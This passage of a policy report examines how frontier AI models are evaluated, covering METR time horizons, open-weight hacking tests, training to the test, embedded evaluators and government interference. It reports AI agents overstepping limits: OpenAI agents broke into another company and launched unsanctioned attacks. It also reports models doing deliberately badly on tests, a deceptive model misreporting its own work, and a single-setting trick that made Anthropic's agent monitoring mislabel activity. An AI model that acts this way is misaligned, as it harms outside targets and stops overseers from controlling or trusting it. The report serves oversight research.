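The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Its tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, partly because it has little human data for the hardest ones. When METR expanded the suite in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks (METR, 2026).

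METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR made its measurement independently but used expert judgement to relate it to OpenAI's threshold. That threshold isn't a number of hours, so even a precise time horizon would have needed such a judgement.

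In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic, or would do so once staff had the new model. It did not aim to verify compliance with any specific Anthropic threshold. The question was close to the subject of Anthropic's own threshold, but METR could answer it without interpreting the company's wording. In its September observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic included both summaries in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

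On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

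Models did worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are getting better at designing evaluations too. METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates newer models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar".

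Companies have started to measure similar time horizons on their own staff's work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with a 26.7-hour estimate for the best models at 80% success. His ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the conflict, because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from other benchmark scores rather than measured by METR, and some of the tasks that employees set may be impossible. Even so, the difference is too large to treat a time horizon as the length of an ordinary job that a model can do unaided. A threshold based on METR's time horizons could trigger long before AI had automated much real research.

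### Models whose makers have promised little

UK AISI also tests open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. After release, the developer can't monitor how people use the model, ban criminals or withdraw it, and users can often remove its safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models that only their developers can run. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest 18 tasks were for people with little security knowledge, and the hardest eight were for experts with over ten years' experience. Each model also had ten attempts at the 32-step attack on a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

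On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't among the best at hacking even when it came out. The institute therefore estimated that open models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for much of 2025.

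The short tasks are better evidence than the simulated networks because there are only a few networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so success on them doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the leading models than the results suggest.

A comparison based on declared thresholds might have left both models out. GLM-5.2 comes from Zhipu, and no Chinese developer, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, had published a framework by December 2025. Unless these companies have done so since, external evaluators have no declared thresholds to test their models against.

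Although the comparison led to no verdict on either model, it gives hospitals, banks and other possible targets a rough idea of how long they have to improve their defences before criminals can download models as capable as today's best closed ones. It could also affect Meta and OpenAI, whose rules depend partly on what rivals have released. Both companies need good measurements of models such as GLM-5.2 to apply those rules properly.

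A capability threshold would also leave out cost. At advertised prices, one run at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with an Anthropic model. An independent definition based on the chance of harm would have to include cost, because at lower prices more people could afford to try and each could try more often.

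### What reports on biological tests left out

Declared thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons among the dangers they cover best, so developers' reports on these weapons should be among the most informative. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using STREAM, a checklist of what an outsider needs to know to judge a test.

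For eight of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report met the criterion fully. For another eight, at least one report met it partly. No report met any of the remaining seven. The reports did not include sample questions from the tests, a full account of how staff had tried to get the best performance from the model, or a concrete statement of what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

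The last omission matters most for declared thresholds. If a company concludes that its model is below the threshold but doesn't say which score would have changed that conclusion, outsiders can't tell whether the model could have failed the test.

Two examples show how much the missing details can matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made its results look like steady progress. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test about solving problems in virology laboratories, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement the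 easier version had hidden. OpenAI probably wasn't avoiding the harder version, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

The study is small and covers reports that are now over a year old. Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies whose reports were unusually detailed, so other developers' reports may well have been worse. They also assessed what companies disclosed, not the quality of the tests, and left out uplift studies and red teaming. Their findings don't by themselves support independent definitions, because a government institute that published a score without sample questions or a description of its method would leave readers with the same problem.

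### Why failing a test proves less than passing it

A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested with poor tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore argues that tests can establish a minimum level of capability but never a maximum. In its main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With better software around it, the model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

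Declared thresholds pose a problem because the finding that most easily lets a company proceed, that its model is below the threshold, is also the hardest to prove. A developer that expects to gain from a low score has less reason to look for better tools. This incentive is not evidence that any company has held back.

A test can also miss a real risk by chance. If a model fails all ten attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using a one-sided 95% limit. After 300 failures and no successes, the limit falls to about 1%, but an attacker who made 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Both calculations assume that the attacker uses the same tools as the evaluator, so they don't apply to an attacker with better tools.

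An independent definition of harm has the same weakness, since any limit on harm is also a claim that a model stays below some level. A model's failure on a test is no better evidence for that claim when someone else sets the limit.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that tests can assess misuse if evaluators are better than attackers at bringing out a model's abilities. Evaluators may, for instance, use a version without safeguards or train it specifically for the dangerous task. If a serious effort fails, that is good evidence that an amateur would fail too, but much weaker evidence about a hostile government's experts. This inference doesn't apply to open-weight models, because attackers, too, can retrain those.

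The argument is harder to answer when the danger comes from the model itself. A model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, or later use abilities that no human had brought out. Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence of what a model would do in situations nobody thought to test. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators can look only for dangers they have imagined. Open-ended evaluation reduces this problem by letting more people imagine dangers, but it can't remove it.

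Tests are also poor at giving early warning. Safety frameworks often assume that a model will show a milder ability before a dangerous one, giving the developer time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the two could appear together, or that the gap between them could be shorter than the time between tests. The release of one much better model might introduce both abilities at once.

### Training to the test

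If developers know which test matters, they may train a model to do well on it without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. They may also test only enough to show that a model is below the threshold. Both are plausible, but there is little direct evidence of either.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that the choice of criterion can change the result. After its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But UK AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in the institute's own simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

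One explanation is that OpenAI had, deliberately or not, trained Astra to behave well in situations like those in its own test. Another is that the two tests measured different things. OpenAI's test involved hard or impossible tasks, whereas the institute based its simulations on an incident in which agents had targeted real people. The published results don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a model with a perfect score on a developer's test of misbehaviour may not do as well on someone else's.

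Two figures for Anthropic, one for help with biological protocols and one for the acceleration of its research, came to 1.97 when the threshold was, or appeared to be, 2. Readers might be suspicious of such near misses, but two cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and METR calculated the second figure itself. Any capability that rises steadily towards a threshold will at some point be just below it.

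A well-known independent test can similarly tempt developers. METR's time horizon attracts a lot of attention, so a developer could gain from training on similar tasks. Such training would explain the big gap between Naam's estimates and the companies' internal figures, but developers' ordinary use of reinforcement learning would explain it equally well. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. METR's older tasks have answers that a computer can check, so models would improve at them faster than at messy office work even if no developer had paid attention to METR.

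Training data can also spoil a test by accident, as OpenAI suspected after Astra's perfect score on known software flaws. Outside evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping their questions secret. METR, for example, requires companies that run models for it not to retain data from its private tasks. A developer testing against its own threshold usually knows the questions as well as the passing score, and may have written both. The risk of training to the test is therefore probably greater with declared thresholds, but it depends more on who holds the questions than on who set the limit. A developer could ask an outsider to write secret questions for its threshold, and a legislature could undermine its limit by publishing the exact test.

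Evaluators could measure the problem by writing two equally difficult sets of questions and publishing only one. If later models scored 90% on the published set and 60% on the secret one, most of the difference would have to come from something other than general ability.

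## Who controls the evaluator under each approach

A developer can avoid a damaging result by getting the limit set high enough for its model to pass (capture of the criterion) or by shaping, delaying or suppressing what the evaluator reports (capture of the verdict).

In the invented intrusion example, an outside body set a limit of 20% on successful attacks, and the model succeeded in 54% of attempts. The developer had no say in that limit. But if its contract with the evaluator let it withhold the report, it could keep anyone else from learning that the model had failed.

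A developer that writes its own thresholds controls the criterion it is tested against. Independent harm definitions make that control harder to get, though the developer can still lobby whoever writes them. Under either approach, the independence of the verdict depends on who grants the evaluator access, who pays it, who chooses what it evaluates, who can edit its report and where its staff hope to work next.

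The two approaches differ in how much they need the company's help. A compliance review depends on internal documents and interviews, which only the company can provide. An evaluator using an independently defined limit can sometimes test a public model without the company's help, as UK AISI could with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. This advantage disappears when the danger comes from unreleased models that a company uses internally.

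### What early visits to Anthropic and OpenAI could see

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes what inside access can add. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the software to mislabel an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator testing the finished model from outside would probably have missed it, whichever threshold it tested against.

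METR and another research group, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI that summer to investigate how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six so the investigators could follow up on problems in early drafts. Even so, they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Because there was so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

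A company can influence the verdict by deciding when to invite evaluators. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may commission one-off reviews when they expect good news. They also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. Such clauses might persuade nervous companies to take part, but they can seriously distort the public record. Suppose ten evaluators test models against the same public limit and four find a breach. If companies can cancel any review before publication, the public might see six passes and no failures, even though every evaluator did honest work and nobody changed the limit.

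For this reason, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously and to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give a specific reason. It could redact sensitive material, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and report whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

### The September pledges

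On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for outside evaluators to have "ongoing, employee-like access" at every frontier developer, and committed Anthropic to granting permanent access immediately (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day.

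Amodei gave the evaluators three jobs: to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", to report incidents, and to help assess whether models and the processes used to train them are safe. The first is a compliance review, so Anthropic would still write the criterion. The other two leave more room for the evaluators' own judgement. Anthropic therefore pledged to give up more control over what the evaluators conclude than over the limit they test against.

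Anthropic also kept some control over publication. It can redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two sceptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, expects redactions to become "a political and commercial question". Chiodo's position goes too far, since a report that explained how to get past a company's monitoring would help attackers. But METR's November study of Anthropic supports the worry behind it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

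Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI said it wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, including whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions. According to Constantin, developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Giving developers time to fix a security flaw protects the public, but if the report describes only the repaired system, readers may never learn how long the company ran the faulty one.

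In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed making them a legal requirement. A law could secure their access even if a later chief executive regretted the pledge.

### What OpenAI granted in November

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside them). The details below come from OpenAI's and the assessors' descriptions, some of which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

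| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved employees |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analysis of models' internal workings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Samples of the model at different stages, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
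| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one used only internally; raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents |

Transluce's access to OpenAI is much greater than the ordinary user access that most evaluators had at the end of 2025, but it isn't what Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further requests for access. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

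The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model was deceiving its users, the full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would see only the results for released models. This matters because outsiders can test released models themselves, at least in part, but have no other way to learn about the internal ones.

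Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule reasonably protects against gossip and misunderstandings, but it gives OpenAI influence over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

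Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on the approved list, even if the employee approaches Apollo first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

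By 4 December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining publicly that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Such a narrow scope could bias the result even if everything in the final report were true. A finding that this part didn't encourage deception would reveal little about the rest, and readers could easily mistake it for a finding about OpenAI's models in general.

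Apollo could make this complaint because it had negotiated the right to discuss its working conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. The right doesn't give Apollo more access, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to present a limited review as a thorough one.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but he argues that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention that earlier, stronger pledge. Altman could still keep it, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027, although they haven't finalised the details.

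### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

Six days after the two pledges, AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what embedded evaluators would need to be credible. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from better terms. The table compares the letter's five conditions with the terms Transluce later accepted at OpenAI.

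| Minimum condition | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent: companies don't own them, give them other significant business or pay them according to their findings, and evaluators keep full editorial control | No payment, though OpenAI covers computing and provides workspace; editorial control with two restrictions |
| Companies host several evaluators with different expertise, who can publish disagreements | OpenAI chose four organisations with different subjects |
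| Evaluators are open about methods, access and terms; they can speak directly to the board; the redaction process has a time limit and protects only specified interests | Terms published; direct contact with a board committee; OpenAI may request redaction of any non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Not among the terms Transluce announced |
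| Access matches that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments | No |

The pilot does reasonably well on independence and variety, but badly on access and publication. Transluce refused payment, which removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back with broader access in 2027 still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI in 2026.

Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which looks to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that might later want to sell to OpenAI would have a financial reason to avoid embarrassing it, so the Forum's condition on ownership may need to cover possible buyers as well as current owners.

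All five conditions protect the verdict. Like the Forum's existing standard for evaluators, they leave open who decides how much danger is too much.

### What employees can tell an evaluator

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, so a company can also influence them through its staff. People who build and run safety systems know things nobody has written down, including where the gaps are, and evaluators can compare what these employees say with the company's official account. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves when an evaluator is present, or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator can't see.

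Companies also have reason to be cautious, because an employee who talks to an evaluator for a legitimate reason can still share something the company is entitled to keep secret.

Clear rules about contact between evaluators and employees could help both. Apollo's list of approved contacts restricts whom Apollo can talk to, but employees on the list at least know that the conversation is allowed. A better arrangement would let any employee speak to an evaluator about safety, specify the few subjects that need permission, and protect those who follow the rules. Charnock and colleagues also want agreements to preserve whistleblowing rights, so that evaluators can raise concerns elsewhere if the agreed channels fail.

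### Who counts as independent under the accord

The White House accord requires outside auditors but doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because the signatories also didn't agree on who is qualified to do the work or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or define the scope so narrowly that it excluded the main risks.

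Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter requirements for auditors could bring her firm more business and exclude some of its competitors. Her proposals therefore deserve scrutiny, especially the suggestion that accreditation should help establish competence. But the gap she describes is real, and some of her proposals wouldn't favour her firm in particular, such as requiring assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start.

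Defining independence would protect the auditors' verdict but would not change the criterion they apply. Under the accord, they would still judge only whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

### The risk of making friends

Deeper access can weaken an evaluator's independence. Chiodo argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he also warns that auditors with a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks "really become part of the company" and find it hard to criticise their friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

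Other industries accept this risk and try to manage it. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and the federal banking regulator has a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Nuclear inspectors rotate between postings. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Accounting firms must disclose relationships that could affect their judgement.

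These rules are harder to copy in AI because there are so few experts. Rotation means a new team has to learn a developer's systems from the beginning, and a long waiting period could discourage people from becoming evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think a complete ban on people with past ties to developers would be impractical. Where rotation isn't possible, they suggest that evaluators' colleagues who don't work inside the company periodically review the findings. This precaution requires few resources, and any evaluator with more than one team could start using it now.

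Unlike METR and Transluce, resident inspectors also work for a public authority, so a power company or bank can't end their contract because it dislikes a finding. An AI company can decline to renew a voluntary pilot without giving a reason.

### Boeing and the limit it didn't write

An outside limit can achieve little if the company being checked does much of the checking, as civil aviation shows. Boeing didn't set the US limit for the most serious failures, a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour, but the US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf.

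Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction in a new flight-control system. After receiving faulty sensor data, the system repeatedly pushed down the noses of two aircraft, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. The pilots couldn't regain control, and 346 people died.

This did not require anyone to raise the limit. To apply even a strict limit, an official has to make assumptions about how a system fails and how people respond, and Boeing had a large influence on those assumptions. An evaluator applying a public limit on biological attacks would need similar assumptions, such as how many people will try and how often they would succeed without AI. If the developer supplied those assumptions, it could get a favourable verdict even if it had no part in writing the limit.

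METR's staff are more independent than Boeing's certifiers were, because they aren't OpenAI's employees. But the aviation regulator had the legal power to demand evidence and refuse certification, while most AI evaluators can see only what a company agrees to show them. An outside criterion still helps, because investigators can compare the company's assumptions with a fixed public standard, but it can't replace an evaluator who is free to question those assumptions before anyone gets hurt.

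### Governments that control the evaluators

Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but they depend on politicians, who have aims of their own. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a *Politico* report relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. A senior US official said that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

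Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI regained access after 17 days. By UK AISI's 2024 estimates, that is long enough for a standard round of tests, so the institute lost time it could have spent checking models that were already public for dangers. The White House didn't need to change any British finding or limit to cause this delay. The institute could still choose its tests as independently as before, but it had no legal power to get the models.

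The US had a plausible reason for going first, since an unreleased model may reveal weaknesses in American systems that officials want to fix before telling even an ally. But that reason is weaker once the developer has released the model publicly.

The US testing centre, CAISI, is less independent of the White House than its place in the Commerce Department suggests. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office had made the request about UK AISI. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

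Two former government officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The account, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a weak institution. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and there has been no permanent leader since. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

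The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed. The halt began before the reported move to the White House, so the move can't have caused it. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could now soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since a better-funded centre might run better tests but still not publish the results.

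There is no public evidence that officials changed a particular result. The clearer concern is what the centre chooses to study. Its July assessment with UK AISI compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with leading American ones, which suits an administration that wants to maintain US leadership in AI. The comparison may be accurate, but an institute that published the weaknesses of Chinese models and not those of American ones would give the public a distorted picture even if everything it published were true.

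Publishing a schedule in advance would make this kind of selection easier to spot. The centre could commit to testing every model above a certain capability, whichever country it came from, and to releasing at least a summary of each result by a fixed date. People would then notice a missing report, and Congress could ask about it. The UK more urgently needs a legal right of access like the EU AI Office's, so that another government can't stop UK tests just by phoning a company.

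## Whether companies and governments act on the findings

An evaluation makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the result. Supporters of testing against developers' own thresholds expect companies to act because companies can't easily disown criteria they wrote. Supporters of independent harm definitions rely more on governments, which can set limits and force companies to respect them. So far, neither companies nor governments have a good public record of acting on what outside evaluators find.

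### What followed 211 adverse findings

The broadest evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center that Stephen Casper and three co-authors published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in these reports, then looked for public evidence that a company or government had acted on them.

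| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that could count as hazards under developers' safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 of 179 (86%) |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 of 211 (19%) |
| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 of 211 |

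Companies responded publicly, in a way that met the study's criteria, to 25 of the 179 significant findings. Policymakers took up a slightly larger share of the adverse findings, 40 in all, but took binding action on only one.

### What the study counted as a response

Each of the 211 findings had to be adverse, rest on empirical evidence, concern a model or developer that the researchers could identify, and point to a credible safety hazard according to developers' public frameworks. The other 909 failed at least one of these conditions, so they weren't all about dangers outside the frameworks. They would include, for example, a reassuring test result about biological weapons and most of what UK AISI learned from the 22 models whose names it withheld, however serious.

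The definition of a response was also strict. The company had to adopt a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. It also had to document the mitigation publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. If a company read an evaluator's report and fixed the problem within a day but told nobody, or announced the fix without mentioning the evaluator, the fix would not count as a response.

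Companies can have good reasons to keep quiet about repairs. Announcing one may draw attention to a weakness that other models still have, and a company facing lawsuits may not want to admit that its product was dangerous. The true rate of inaction is therefore probably lower than 86%, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. For companies to have acted on more than half of the significant findings, they must have dealt with at least 65 of the 154 without documenting it in the way the study required. That is possible, but a company can't expect much credit for being accountable to outsiders if they can't see how it responded.

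When the study came out, a finding from August 2026 had had less than four months to draw a response. Most of the 42-month period also came before there were legal penalties. California's SB 53 was in force for only the last eight months, and the European Commission gained its power to fine developers only in the final month. The single binding action is therefore weak evidence of how governments will use their new powers.

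### Do companies answer to their own thresholds?

The 86% figure is a problem for defenders of declared thresholds. The study selected hazards that developers themselves had described as serious. If naming a danger in a published framework made companies answerable for it, there should be many more cases of a company publicly acting on such a danger after an outsider reported it.

Even so, companies didn't necessarily break their promises in those 154 cases, because a finding can concern a hazard that a framework covers without showing that a model crossed the framework's threshold. For example, an evaluator might find that a model helps novices with one difficult step in making a pathogen. If the developer's threshold for biological weapons requires significant help with the whole process, the company could do nothing and still comply. A compliance review would record a pass, while the Belfer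 researchers might record a significant risk with no response.

This means that a company can comply with its framework without publicly responding to many credible warnings, and vague commitments make it hard to tell when a response is due. Defenders could argue that the frameworks are working as designed by reserving expensive safeguards for the worst cases, and they may be right about some findings.

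The study can't show whether independent definitions would do better. It includes only findings connected to developers' frameworks, so it can't compare them with equally serious findings that matter only under someone else's definition. Companies might ignore 95% of those, in which case declared thresholds would be helping a little. If they ignored only 70%, perhaps because a regulator or newspapers cared more about those harms, the thresholds would look counterproductive. The evaluators behind the 449 reports also used many different criteria. Some compared models with older ones, and some set no explicit limit.

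A direct comparison would need pairs of findings about the same developer, similar in severity and publicity, where one shows a breach of the developer's own threshold and the other a breach of an outside limit. Researchers could then count how many of each led to a fix within, say, 90 days. There are currently too few precise thresholds of either kind to find many such pairs.

### Scores for the White House promises of 2023

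An older study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on their promises rather than their response to findings. The Biden White House had obtained eight voluntary commitments from them, on subjects such as outside testing, sharing information about risks and protecting models from theft. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

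They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and made 480 judgements. A company got a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses didn't count.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters, which a thief could use to run a model without its developer's safeguards. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 companies scored zero.

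As in the Belfer study, a company that discloses nothing looks the same as one that has done nothing. Silence is weak evidence of inaction on security, because a company may not want to describe its defences and some signatories hardly develop models. It is much stronger evidence on public reporting, because a company that promises to report something and publishes nothing has broken that promise.

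The scores can also make companies look better than they are. One indicator is whether a company advances AI safety research, which a modest programme could satisfy. Wang and colleagues also can't tell whether a company acted because of the commitments or would have done the same things anyway. The highest-scoring companies were among the largest developers, with plenty of staff to do safety work and write about it.

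These promises mixed the two approaches, since a government obtained them but companies signed voluntarily. They were still hard to check, because no one set up a way to monitor the companies and much of the wording was too vague to show what would count as success. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making such commitments, companies publish a report on what they have done. If the signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 did this, their reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

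Even with fuller disclosure, companies might not act on the findings. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, compared public statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with their companies' commercial behaviour and positions on legislation. It concluded that their stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

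### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests. This is the clearest recent example of a company following its own standard even when that meant giving up a planned release. OpenAI had intended to use the model in ChatGPT and Codex. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, writes that it was meant to handle harder tasks with less human help. In tests, it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

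OpenAI decided not to release its new model and to work on making its next models safer instead. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what work it had done. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it scored worse than its predecessor on evaluations of both.

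This is good evidence that companies sometimes let safety tests interfere with a launch, but weaker evidence for testing against declared thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for models that act against their developers' wishes, and Jain referred to a "bar" without connecting it to a published level. An external evaluator couldn't have looked up the bar beforehand, or shown that OpenAI had failed to meet it if the company had launched anyway.

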